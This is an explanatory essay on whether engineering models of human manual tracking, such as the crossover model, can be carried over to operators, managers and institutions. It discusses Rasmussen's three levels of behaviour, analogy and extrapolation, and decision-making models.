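# Do models of human tracking skill apply to decisions and institutions?

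## The tracking model and Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour

Manual control theory uses equations to describe how a person steers a machine. It began with gun turrets and aircraft in the 1940s. Its best-known result is that a trained person who keeps a changing error near zero acts almost like a simple linear device with a gain, a time delay and some noise. Engineers use that result to estimate how a pilot and an aircraft will behave together.

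Some writers have since applied the vocabulary used for pilots to plant operators, managers, governments and the people who oversee AI systems, describing them as controllers with a bandwidth and a lag. A few conclude that such people can or cannot keep up with a fast process. How well supported those conclusions are depends on what the original model contains and on the conditions under which experimenters found it to hold.

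### The tracking experiment

In the standard laboratory task, called compensatory tracking, a person tries to keep a moving dot on a fixed reference line on a screen. The person moves a stick, which drives a simulated machine (the controlled element), and the machine's output moves the dot. The screen shows only the error, which is the gap between the dot and the line, so the person cannot tell whether the dot has drifted because the target moved or because the last correction was too large.

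*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review for NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, is the fullest account of this work. It begins with a demonstration in which a professional flight instructor, already well practised at the task, watched a cathode ray tube and gripped a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger while an analogue computer simulated the aircraft. The target's motion looked random. In many of these experiments it is a sum of about ten sine waves, chosen so that the person cannot find a pattern and start to anticipate, which would change what the experiment measures.

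The equipment has become cheaper, but the task has hardly changed. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) had eleven university students use a laptop and a games joystick to track a target whose motion combined seven sine waves, the fastest taking about four seconds per cycle.

### The describing function and the remnant

A 1930 report for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee held that a mathematical treatment of controlled flight was almost impossible, because pilots changed their methods to suit each aircraft. During the Second World War, Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, nevertheless attempted a mathematical treatment of how men aimed power-driven guns. He hoped that the gunner's movements would be roughly proportional to some simple property of the aiming error, and he treated whatever was left over separately.

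In the instructor's records, when the stick set the speed of the dot, the stick trace closely resembled the error trace, rescaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds, apart from some small random wiggles. The linear rule that accounts for most of the movement (here, "multiply the error by a constant and wait 0.14 seconds") is called the describing function. The wiggles are the remnant, the part of the person's output that the rule does not explain. Engineers call the two together a quasi-linear model.

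A describing function applies only to the situation in which it was measured, so a new machine or a new kind of input needs a new one. Measuring it also requires a strong disturbance from outside the loop, because the person moves the stick in response to the error, and those movements in turn change the error. If the person's own noise outweighs the outside input, a common way of calculating the person's response gives the inverse of the machine's response instead. McRuer and Krendel list this as a pitfall, and it is a serious one for anyone fitting the model to records from a loop that no experimenter is disturbing.

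### The crossover model

The 1930 report was right that pilots change their methods. It missed how regular the change is. Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that whatever machine they put in the loop, the person adjusted until person and machine *together* behaved in nearly the same way:

Yp · Yc = ωc · exp(−τs) / s

Yp is the person's describing function and Yc is the response of the controlled element. Their product describes one trip from an error on the screen to the resulting movement of the dot. Engineers write such responses in terms of the variable s. Dividing by s means adding up over time, as a bath adds up the flow from a tap, which is what an integrator does. Multiplying by exp(−τs) means waiting τ seconds, where τ is the effective delay, a single number that stands for all the lags in seeing, processing and moving the muscles. The crossover frequency, ωc, is the frequency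 at which the gain around the loop falls to one. It is measured in radians per second, and about 6.3 radians per second equal one cycle per second.

In the time domain, the model is dm/dt = ωc · e(t − τ). The output m changes at a rate equal to ωc times the error e from τ seconds earlier, so a larger ωc means a more aggressive response to the same error.

The name marks the range in which the equation holds. Well below the crossover frequency the gain is large and the output follows the target closely, whatever the details. Well above it the gain is so small that the person's corrections achieve almost nothing. In between, the equation fits well, and this is the region that decides whether the loop is stable. The crossover frequency is also a rough measure of the loop's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow. (In other fields "bandwidth" often means an amount of information, which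 is a different quantity.)

The table gives McRuer and Krendel's results for four simple machines. The first column of delays comes from the demonstration records, matched by eye. The typical values come from later, more careful measurements with an input that reached 2.5 radians per second.

| What the stick sets | Yc | What the person does | Delay in the demonstration | Typical ωc and τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
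| Position of the dot | Kc | Responds to the error added up over time | 0.18 s (a less practised subject) | – |
| Speed of the dot | Kc/s | Responds in proportion to the error | 0.14 s | 4.75 rad/s, 0.18 s |
| Acceleration of the dot | Kc/s² | Responds to how fast the error is changing | 0.43 s | 3.25 rad/s, 0.33 s |
| Speed, but the dot runs away if left alone | Kc/(s − 2) | Responds in proportion to the error | 0.07 s | 4.9 rad/s, 0.13 s |

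The person integrates when the machine does not. If the machine integrates twice, the person cancels one of the integrations by reacting to the trend of the error, which lengthens their delay. The person also adjusts their gain. If the experimenter makes the machine twice as sensitive, a practised subject pushes half as hard and ωc stays the same. In the runaway case the overall form differs slightly, but it is effectively the same at frequencies well above the rate of divergence.

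People also readjust in the middle of a run. Tohidi and Yildiz changed the machine's gain and time constant after 70 seconds, and built a model that adapts to restore the crossover form. The model's output almost always stayed between the highest and lowest outputs of the eleven participants. Their statistical test adds less evidence than it seems to, because it averages signed differences over time. A model whose output was above a person's half the time and below it the other half could still pass.

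Much of the equation's form comes from the task rather than from human psychology, because any good controller of these machines has to be stable and needs a high gain at low frequencies to be accurate. The variation between runs supports this. Pilots hardly vary near the crossover frequency, where sloppiness would hurt their performance, and drift into personal styles at low frequencies, where it matters little. The delay, the remnant and the difficulty of reacting to trends come from the human pilot.

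Even the delay varies with the task and the input. For very slow inputs, McRuer and Krendel estimate it at about 0.3 seconds when the person only has to smooth the error, rising to about 0.8 seconds in the hardest case, where the person must respond to the error's acceleration. It shrinks by roughly 0.08 seconds for each radian per second of extra bandwidth in the input, mostly because people tense their muscles. These figures come from motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention, so an ordinary pilot on an ordinary flight would be slower.

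### A worked example

Take a person with an effective delay of 0.3 seconds. How hard can this person push?

Suppose the error swings back and forth as a sine wave. The integrator in the loop puts the correction a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) behind the error, and the delay adds a further lag of ωτ radians. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, the correction arrives with its sign reversed and adds to the error. At the crossover frequency, ωc, the loop returns each swing at full size, so the total lag there must stay below half a cycle, which requires ωc · τ < π/2. If ωc · τ equals π/2, the dot swings indefinitely. With τ = 0.3 seconds, the limit on ωc is about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.83 cycles per second.

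A sensible person keeps the crossover frequency, ωc, below the point where corrections start adding to the error, which happens when the total lag reaches 180 degrees. At ωc = 3.5 radians per second, the 0.3-second delay contributes 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 radians of lag, or 60 degrees, and the integrator contributes 90. The remaining 30 degrees are called the phase margin.

If a gust knocks the dot one unit off the line, nothing happens for 0.3 seconds. The dot then moves back at 3.5 units per second and crosses the line about 0.6 seconds after the gust. Because the person is still responding to an error that is already gone, the dot overshoots by 0.55 units, then by 0.29 units on the way back, and takes about two and a half seconds to settle within a tenth of a unit of the line. A person who corrected more gently, with ωc at 1.2 radians per second, would never overshoot and would settle in about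 1.4 seconds.

Pushing is still useful because most disturbances are not single knocks. For an input spread evenly over frequencies up to some limit ωi, well below the crossover frequency ωc, McRuer and Krendel derive a mean squared error of about one third of (ωi/ωc)² times the mean squared input. If the input's frequencies reach 0.5 radians per second, the typical error is about 8 per cent of the typical input for the aggressive person and 24 per cent for the gentle one.

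Aggressive correction reduces error at low frequencies but increases it at higher ones. When a disturbance swings at 3.5 radians per second, or once every 1.8 seconds, the aggressive person's error is nearly twice what it would be if they let go of the stick. In this example, correction helps only against swings slower than about one every two and a half seconds. Trained subjects behave as though they know this, lowering their gain when the input's bandwidth reaches about four fifths of the crossover frequency.

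This arithmetic means little unless the crossover frequency and the delay come from the same person doing the same task. Tohidi and Yildiz calculated the crossover frequency for their reference model, 4.5 radians per second, from formulas fitted to older data, but they used their own participants' average delay of 0.3 seconds. The product is 1.35 radians, which leaves a phase margin of only 13 degrees. In the older measurements, a crossover frequency that high went with a delay of less than 0.2 seconds.

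### Where the tracking model stops

Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) state in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* that the model is valid only for tracking with a compensatory display. When people see the target and the dot separately, as they would through a windscreen, they can respond to the target directly without waiting for an error to appear. Acting this way, on a prediction or a learned pattern, is called feedforward.

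Feedforward avoids the delay when the future is predictable. The psychologist Richard Pew found that people following a single sine wave switch from correcting errors to generating the pattern themselves between 0.5 and 1 cycle per second. The example's ceiling of 0.83 cycles per second falls within that range, so people seem to stop relying on feedback at about the frequency where it would stop working.

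The model also assumes that conditions stay constant. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) notes that such models hold within a set envelope and in steady surroundings, but may fail when something on the aircraft breaks. *Fundamental Issues in Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2016) criticises the field for still relying mainly on methods from the 1960s, and calls for models whose parameters can change while the person adapts. Both papers are by specialists in manual control, and their doubts concern people operating controls by hand.

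### Signals, signs and symbols

In the early 1980s Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was working on control rooms for nuclear and chemical plants, where operators spend little time on manual tracking. He sorted their behaviour into three levels. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. The tracking task belongs at this level, though Rasmussen thought it unusual because most skilled movement relies on feedforward. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue triggers a stored procedure, which the operator learned from experience or a manual and can usually describe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The operator has to state a goal, reason from a mental model of how the plant works, and try out plans in thought or in practice.

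The three levels operate at the same time. A driver steers by skill while following a rule about junctions and wondering what a new engine noise might be.

The levels differ most clearly in how a person uses information. Rasmussen showed this with a single flowmeter, a dial that shows how much liquid is passing through a pipe. An operator who has to hold the flow at a set point (a target value) watches the gap between the needle and the mark and keeps adjusting the valve. The reading is then a *signal*, a continuous quantity that directly guides movement. This is compensatory tracking, and the crossover model could in principle describe it.

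Another operator glances at the same dial during a routine. If the valve is open and the needle is off its mark, the operator adjusts the flow. If the valve is shut and the needle still shows some flow, the operator recalibrates the meter. Here the reading is a *sign*. The operator uses it to choose from a stock of actions, and its exact value matters only for which side of a threshold it falls on.

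If the operator recalibrates the meter and the needle still shows flow through a closed valve, no rule covers the situation. The operator has to work out from the reading what is happening in the pipe, and may conclude that there is a leak. The reading has become a *symbol*, something to reason with. The dial and the position of the needle are the same as in the second case.

People can get stuck at the wrong level of behaviour. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that he had used the emergency procedure to interpret a high level in the pressurizer. The procedure covered only accidents the designers had foreseen, and he took the reading as a sign of too much water. A shorter reaction time would not have helped him, and no value of ωc or τ describes the mistake.

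The crossover model becomes difficult to apply with the second operator. A describing function relates a continuous output to a continuous error, but a rule for acting when a needle crosses a line has no obvious gain. A person working out whether a pipe leaks may do nothing visible for ten minutes and then shut down the plant. Rasmussen doubted that control models would extend that far, though others have tried to extend them.

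### Supervisory control

Automation has moved many people out of the tracking loop. In supervisory control, an automatic system does the tracking while a person sets its goals, monitors it, and steps in at intervals. Eraslan and colleagues distinguish this from arrangements in which the pilot takes over entirely in an emergency, or the pilot and autopilot act on the controls at the same time. In the supervisory version of their flight simulation, the autopilot flew a damaged aircraft while the pilot judged how bad the damage was and how much performance to give up to keep some control power in reserve. The pilot passed these judgements to the autopilot as two numbers.

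*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) had sixteen people operate a robotic arm both by joystick and through a supervisory system that used their gaze. Their eyes moved between the main regions of the task about 50 times a minute with the joystick and about 28 times under supervisory control. They also looked at each region for longer at a stretch under supervisory control, 0.51 seconds against 0.40. Eye movements measure how people spread their attention, not their crossover frequency, but these results suggest that the supervisor is no longer correcting one error after another.

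A supervisor is still part of a feedback loop in a loose sense. The supervisor receives information, compares it with a goal and issues an instruction, all of which takes time. So does a manager reading monthly accounts or a central bank setting an interest rate. But a machine or a subordinate now runs the fast inner loop, where experimenters measured the 0.3 seconds, and the person above works mostly with signs and symbols. Which parts of the tracking model, if any, still hold when the controller is a reasoning person, a committee or a state?

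## What a valid transfer of the model would have to preserve

The requirements for a valid transfer depend on how much of the model someone means to carry over. Calculating how often a ministry can change course requires far more evidence than calling it slow to respond, even though both use the same terms.

The strongest claim is that the numbers measured in tracking tasks also hold for other tasks. A person overseeing a chemical plant or a budget would then also have an effective delay of a few tenths of a second, and could follow changes up to a little under one cycle per second. Hardly anyone would say this outright about a budget, but a writer can imply it without meaning to by calling a figure measured with a joystick "human bandwidth".

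A weaker claim is that the equation still holds, but with different numbers. A manager adjusting production would then act, together with the factory, like an integrator with a delay of weeks. The equation implies that a loop at the edge of stability swings with a period of exactly four times the delay, which is 1.2 seconds for a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds and four months for a manager whose corrections take effect a month late. It also implies that if the factory began to respond differently, the manager would change their own behaviour to compensate.

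A still weaker claim is that only general constraints carry over. Anyone who corrects errors late has to limit how hard they correct, whether or not they respond in proportion to the error. Working out an exact period or limit requires a description of the particular loop. Some writers borrow only the vocabulary of gain, lag and bandwidth. These terms may suggest where to look, but they can't be used on their own to predict what the manager will do.

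Evidence against one of these claims does not refute the weaker ones. A stronger claim also needs its own evidence, since showing that a manager reacts late does not establish the equation.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes the philosopher Peter Achinstein's warning against drawing analogies from shared logical rules alone. The relation "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

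Shared form is sometimes much more useful than that. The equations for an ideal fluid resemble those for a twisted solid, and engineers know both sets, so they can run water through pipes to predict the stresses in a structure they have not yet built. A manager described as "a gain with a delay" is closer to the example of the swans until someone has measured how the manager responds.

In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy. The two systems must share observable features. In the familiar system, those features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument projects onto the second system. And the familiar system must have no essential property or cause that the second is known to lack. On Hesse's account, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

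The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these requirements too strict, because the first rules out good arguments in mathematics and what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, instead requires that the familiar system show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and that the new system have no critical difference that would prevent the same connection.

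For tracking, Bartha's first condition requires an explanation of why person and machine together resemble an integrator with a delay. Good control in this task requires that form, and the person can supply it because they see the error continuously, have practised and are free to adjust. These are the features to look for in a manager. Pilots and managers both respond to feedback, but that similarity is too general to support applying the equation to managers.

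### The extrapolator's circle

Looking for those features in the manager leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with a simple example. Researchers find that X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step, Z. To learn whether X also causes Y in a second population, they check whether X leads to Z and Z leads to Y there. If both links hold, they can conclude that X causes Y in the second population without using the results from the first.

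To justify using the tracking equation for a manager, a researcher would have to show that the manager's corrections follow errors in a regular way, with a steady delay, and that the manager and factory together behave like an integrator near the crossover frequency. A researcher who had shown this would already have a model of the manager and would not need the comparison with pilots.

How serious the circle is depends on the claim. Khosrowi separates three ways in which two populations can differ: in the values of the relevant variables, in the parameters for how strongly one variable affects another, and in the causal structure. A claim about the equation requires only the same structure, while a claim about numbers also requires the same parameters. But mistakes about structure do the most damage. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra tuition helps pupils at one set of schools by letting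 them review their lessons. At another set, classmates look down on pupils who need it, and their confidence and marks fall. Adjusting the first result for how many pupils receive tuition would not predict the second.

Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to study the mechanism thoroughly in the familiar system and then compare only certain stages of it in the new one. The best stages to compare are late ones through which every effect has to pass. Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, though how strongly depends on how each species metabolises it. To find out whether it also causes cancer in people, researchers could compare late steps in the process without repeating the animal experiments on humans.

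A control loop has a late stage of this kind. A manager's decision affects the factory only through an order, so if orders take two weeks to arrive, no correction can take effect sooner. An observer can establish this limit without knowing how the manager reasons. Partial information can therefore support a claim about constraints, whereas using the equation requires nearly complete information.

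Khosrowi doubts that process tracing helps much with prediction. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had liver cancer, so researchers had to attribute an effect they could observe. Forecasting how people will manage a process that nobody has run yet is harder, because there are no late stages to inspect.

### Five conditions behind the tracking result

In McRuer's experiments, the person saw one error, knew the target, could not predict the input, had trained for the task, and controlled a machine whose dynamics stayed constant. Researchers have since relaxed all five conditions in tasks that are still manual. *Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017) reviews much of that work, which shows how far the model can be extended before it is applied to decisions or institutions.

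When the display shows the target and the machine's output separately, researchers cannot recover distinct responses to target, output and error from the records, because the error is the difference between the other two. Several models may fit the records equally well. Even with the fuller display, people who are under stress or have not yet learned the task may still react to the error alone.

It can be uncertain which target a person is following. In the model that Mulder and colleagues favour for experiments where people see part of the target's future path, people steer mainly by a point ahead, typically 0.6 to 2 seconds away, and often ignore the path's quicker turns. The error they correct is the gap between the machine's present position and a smoothed version of the target's future position, which the display does not show. One parameter describes how closely they follow the target,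 and at zero they ignore it and only keep the machine steady. An analyst who calculated the error from the official target would give the model the wrong input, and the same could easily happen with an institution whose working target differs from its published one.

Predictable targets distort the delay most. Once people tracking a fast sine wave switch from correcting errors to generating the pattern, as Pew found, their hand can move with almost no lag behind the target. That lag doesn't measure how quickly they could react to a surprise. In one experiment, people tracked targets made of two, three or four sine waves, and in some sets the waves were harmonic, meaning that their frequencies were multiples of a common one. A linear model predicted equal performance on harmonic and non-harmonic sets, but people did distinctly better on the harmonic ones, and the fitted delay in their response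 to the target was close to zero. Among twelve people tracking targets made of steady ramps, four showed signs of a negative delay, because they were anticipating where the target would go.

Training changes the gain and how much a person relies on the trend of the error. As 24 beginners practised a tracking task in a flight simulator, their gains rose and their reliance on the trend fell, both slowly over many runs, so a gain fitted early in training would have been too low later. Inexperience does not necessarily invalidate the form of the model, though. *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025) concludes that engineers can treat a novice as linear and constant, with an added random part, when designing a system in which the novice follows guidance from someone elsewhere. It adds that the best settings may differ between individuals.

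The evidence on how people adapt when a machine changes is mixed. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people adapted to a new gain or reversed controls in about half a second, and brought the error back to its usual level within one to three seconds. Mulder and colleagues give preliminary results for a harder change, in which a stick that had roughly set the machine's speed came to roughly set its acceleration. Over three runs, people responded less to the error and more to its rate of change, as theory predicts. But they lagged behind the ideal adjustment, varied considerably between runs, and sometimes changed their behaviour when the machine had not changed. A single gain and delay cannot describe a person during such a transition.

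Mulder and colleagues conclude that the field can model "only the exception in manual control", because its successful models assume a person who is purely reactive and never changes. They argue that realistic tasks nearly always let people look ahead and often require them to adapt, and that the ability to adapt is often the only reason for keeping people in automated systems. If so, a model with constant parameters leaves out what the person is there to do, and this omission matters more for a plant supervisor than for someone following a dot.

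Constant models are still in use and may be good enough for a fixed task. In *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, Bonner and Kirchner (2026) fit a single model to many simulated trials in which a person controls the position of a quadcopter drone. Their method is designed to tolerate, rather than explain, natural variation in the person's responses.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

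If the tracking equation fits a manager's records well, the fit may reflect the manager's environment more than the manager. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that the behaviour of a well-adapted person mostly reflects the environment to which they have adapted, and reveals only a few limits of the mind behind it. Rasmussen applied this to skilled control, arguing that a model of optimal performance is mainly a model of the environment as seen through the person. Its success does not validate it as a model of the person; only its limits and characteristic errors can do that. A committee that controlled the same process equally well might produce the same equation while working in an entirely different way.

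Fitting a linear model adds another problem, because the fitted gain can change even when the operator's rule does not. An operator might always push the stick fully left or fully right, depending on which side of the line the dot is on. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the best linear description still accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the stick's position. Its gain is inversely proportional to the typical error, so it halves when the errors double in size.

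Suppose this operator has a reaction delay and the stick sets the speed of the dot. With no outside disturbance, the dot crosses the line, keeps moving at full speed until the operator reacts, and then turns back. If the machine becomes twice as sensitive, the dot overshoots twice as far. The errors double, so the operator's fitted gain halves and the fitted crossover frequency does not change. McRuer found this same adjustment in pilots, but the operator here has not changed how they respond. Gaines calls such apparent adaptation an artefact of linear modelling.

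Gaines also shows records from a human operator who tracked a ten-second sine wave while the lag in the machine gradually changed. When the lag was about a quarter of a second, the operator's hand traced a delayed sine wave made up of small, separate movements. When it was about 0.7 seconds, the hand made large, rapid jabs. Linear fits to the two stretches would give very different models, and only the first would match well. Yet the stretches were only a few seconds apart, and Gaines thought it plausible that the operator's strategy had not changed at all.

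A model without continuous correction can also fit human tracking extremely well. One from 1965 samples the error and how fast it is changing about every 150 milliseconds, then moves the hand with bursts of full force. On a simple task, its output correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with that of highly trained operators, and its movements looked far more like theirs than a linear model's did.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with judgments that involve no movement. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, treated the facts available to a clinician as inputs and used regression to predict the clinician's decisions. He called such equations paramorphic, a term from mineralogy for crystals with the same chemical composition but different structures, because an equation can reproduce the judgments without describing the reasoning behind them. For example, if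 a judge rates cases by multiplying two scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a low score on either one produces a low rating. An equation that adds the scores, with suitable weights, still accounts for 86 per cent of the variance in that judge's ratings.

Even the weights may mean little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear equations with random weights but the right signs predicted outcomes better than real judges did. His later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, reviews evidence that equations can beat clinical intuition even without optimized weights. These results concern predicting outcomes, not imitating judges. Still, if a wide range of weights will work, finding one set that does is poor evidence of what anyone was weighing.

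Comparing a linear model with a better alternative can reveal patterns in people's judgments that the linear model misses. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected clinicians' judgments of mental disorder from personality-test profiles, and researchers had looked for nonlinear reasoning in them without finding any. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses the data with models that account for how widely each patient's scores are scattered. These models fit better than the linear model, which researchers had kept because nobody had tried a good alternative.

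### Four tests

Anyone who applies the tracking equation to a plant operator, a firm or a government should therefore be able to say whether correction follows error, whether the relation between them is stable, whether the gain adapts to the process, and how large the remnant is. The equation applies only if all four answers are satisfactory, and numerical claims also require measured values that match. The general constraints mostly require only that corrections depend on errors and arrive late.

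The timing of a response shows what prompted it only when something unexpected happens. If a factory makes more ice cream every June as orders rise, the manager may be reacting to the orders or following the calendar. A sudden fire at a competitor's plant would help an analyst tell which, because a manager who works by feedback will respond only after orders have jumped. An outside shock also lets the analyst avoid McRuer and Krendel's pitfall of fitting the model to an undisturbed loop.

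To check whether the relation between error and response is stable, an analyst can fit it on one stretch of the record and use it to predict another. A manager who waits for a quarterly meeting, or acts only when losses pass some threshold, will respond differently to similar errors. Stability is hard to establish in slow processes. Someone tracking a dot makes dozens of corrections in a minute, while a manager with monthly figures has twelve chances a year, and the manager, the goals and the business may all change before there is enough data. Averaging over a long record would hide those changes.

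The obvious way to test the gain is to make the process twice as sensitive and see whether the person pushes half as hard. The left-or-right operator passes that test without adapting, so a second test should leave the process alone and make the disturbances larger. A proportional controller's fitted gain then stays roughly the same, while the left-or-right operator's falls once the disturbances dominate the error. McRuer's finding does not describe a person whose gain does not adapt at all, though that person may still be controlling by feedback, and delay still limits how hard they can push.

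The size of the remnant has to be judged against a standard. In experiments from the early 1960s that Gaines summarises, Hall counted pilots as linear if the root-mean-square size of the remnant was less than 5 per cent of that of their output. Pilots met this standard with quick, well-damped machines, which they also rated as good to fly. With slow, poorly damped machines, they switched frantically between the two ends of the stick's travel. By the same measure, the left-or-right operator would have a remnant of about 60 per cent. Nobody has an equivalent threshold for a firm or a ministry, where the records are shorter and the disturbances less controlled. The remnant is therefore most informative when compared with that of a rival model fitted to the same records, such as a simple threshold rule or a forecast.

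## Rasmussen's objection and the attempts to answer it

Engineers had already begun to extend control models from steering to decisions when Rasmussen published his objection in 1983. He was writing for control room designers, who wanted to predict how operators would behave in accidents that had not yet happened. Aviation researchers had long used equations to model pilots' behavior. As autopilots took over more of the flying, researchers were adapting the models based on optimal control theory to pilots' higher-level decisions, and some were trying to apply them to process plants.

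Rasmussen did not call this a mistake, but he thought its value depended on the task. If moving the controls was no longer the main difficulty and had become a general skill, like using a keyboard, the part of the model that described movement might be unnecessary, and it could be simpler to model the decision on its own.

### Rasmussen's argument

Rasmussen began with the definition of purposive behaviour. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, whose ideas helped to found cybernetics, had defined it as behaviour modified along the way by signals from the goal. Rasmussen found this too narrow, because people can also act for a purpose by choosing an action that worked before and carrying it out without correction. Someone signing a cheque does not steer each stroke by eye. They learned the pattern from feedback on earlier attempts.

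Rasmussen thought tracking was unusual even among skilled actions, because people correct a visible error only in slow, precise movements, such as drawing or assembling parts. In faster sequences, sensory feedback arrives too late for this.

An operator following a rule may never state a goal, and relies on the procedure because it worked in the past. Starting up a plant can take many steps, and the operator may not see until near the end whether the startup has worked. Making corrections halfway through requires understanding how the plant is responding, which is already knowledge-based behaviour.

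At that level the person has to choose a goal, and usually tests plans against it mentally. Rasmussen thought that acting, comparing the final outcome with the goal and trying again would be too inefficient, because it would often be a blind search. A tracking model leaves out most of this work, since the experimenter supplies the target and the display shows the error.

Rasmussen concluded that no single quantitative model could cover all three levels. Well-trained people doing a structured task behave alike because the task leaves them little choice, so an equation can describe their behaviour. In an unfamiliar emergency, the response depends on what a particular person knows and prefers. He wanted separate models for the different categories of behaviour, and a qualitative framework to specify where each model applies. The framework would help a designer predict, for instance, whether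 a new alarm will trigger a routine or make the operator stop and think. He did not expect equations to eventually replace it.

Rasmussen's objection is stronger against applying a single equation to decisions than against applying the idea of feedback. A person who tries a plan on a mental model, finds that it fails and changes it is still comparing a result with a goal. But the comparison happens in thought, so nobody can measure its gain or delay from the movement of a valve. Rasmussen's own framework of separate models is also incomplete. It needs some account of how people move between the models, and he admitted that it was very difficult to study how well-practised routines interfere with the reasoning an emergency requires.

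### What the gauges meant at Three Mile Island

Rasmussen took his main example from the operators at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the gauge on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, showed a high water level. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, interpreted the reading according to the emergency procedure, and the crew cut back the emergency water supply.

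Frederick told Congress that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications" of what is happening in the system, so the operators had to infer it. His colleague Craig Faust said they had been considering several procedures and were still looking for the right one, but nobody had written it.

A tracking model starts from an error, e = r − y, where r is the target and y is the measured state. The crew needed to track the amount of water around the reactor core, but no instrument displayed it. If they used the pressurizer level as y, the error had the wrong sign, because the gauge indicated too much water when there was too little.

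Someone who had only the valve records might conclude that the crew had controlled the water level competently. The crew's mistake was to treat that level as a measure of the water in the whole system. Until someone questioned this assumption, nobody had a useful error to correct. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift had a second valve closed.

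This is testimony from people explaining their own actions after an accident, and Rasmussen used it as an illustration, not a test. He doubted that such reports reveal how people process information, but thought they could show which kind of behaviour was involved. Faust's account shows fairly clearly that the crew were looking for a rule when no existing rule fitted.

### Adding a decision rule to an estimator

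Engineers had worked out some of the best replies to Rasmussen's objection before he raised it, without building on McRuer's describing function. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, traces most extensions beyond manual control to a different account of the pilot, the optimal control model.

This model assumes that a trained person performs as well as their own delays and noise allow. An estimator works out the state of the machine from a late and noisy view of the display. A predictor compensates for the delay, and a control law turns the result into a stick movement. To model a decision, researchers kept the estimator and the predictor and replaced the control law with a rule for choosing.

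The estimator is a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining a prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If the prediction is 10, the display shows 14, and the two are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 12. If the measurement has three times the variance of the prediction, the new estimate is 11. The difference between the predicted and displayed values, 4 in both cases, is called the residual.

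Levison and Tanner applied this to the simple task of judging whether a signal partly hidden by noise is still within its permitted limits. The estimator supplies a best guess and its uncertainty, and the decision rule picks the answer with the lower expected loss. If the upper limit is 1, the estimate is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the signal has crossed the limit. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the person should answer that the signal is within bounds. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 3, that answer has an expected loss of 0.93, against 0.69 for raising the alarm, so the person should now raise the alarm even though the estimate is the same.

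Levison (1972) reported in *A control theory model for human decision making* that the model, with fixed parameter values, predicted people's scores to within 10 per cent when they judged one or two signals. When people had to steer at the same time, the two tasks interfered, and the results did not allow a conclusive test. The experimenters had defined the signal, the limits and the penalty for each mistake, and anyone applying the model to a manager would have to find all of these first.

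In *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, Gai and Curry (1976) modelled a harder judgement, whether something has gone wrong at an unknown moment. Their model adds up the filter's residuals. While everything works, positive and negative residuals tend to cancel out. After a failure, they mostly have the same sign, so the total grows until it passes a threshold.

The arithmetic follows the statistician Abraham Wald's test for reaching a decision with as few observations as possible. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and a failure shifts their average by 1, each observation adds the residual minus 0.5 to the evidence for a failure. If the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of either kind of error, the threshold is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9, and detection takes roughly six observations. Detecting a failure half as large takes about 24. Wald's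 test assumes that the same condition holds throughout, so a long period without a failure would count as evidence against one that has just begun. Gai and Curry modified the test to allow for a change partway through.

*Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975), the doctoral thesis behind the model, includes an experiment in which two people watched simulated automatic landings for instrument failures. In the second set of trials, one of them took an average of 14 seconds to notice the smallest glide-slope failure and 5 seconds to notice the largest. For airspeed failures, the times were 62 and 20 seconds. The model's predictions fitted well, but Gai chose three parameters by trial and error and changed the value of another to fit the second set. He also acknowledged avoiding the question of how people actually do the processing.

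Other experiments in the thesis varied the strength of the signal from one judgement to the next, and no single decision strategy fitted everyone. When successive signals were related, people tended to repeat their last answer even if it had been wrong. Personal habits evidently affected these judgements more than they affect tracking near the crossover frequency.

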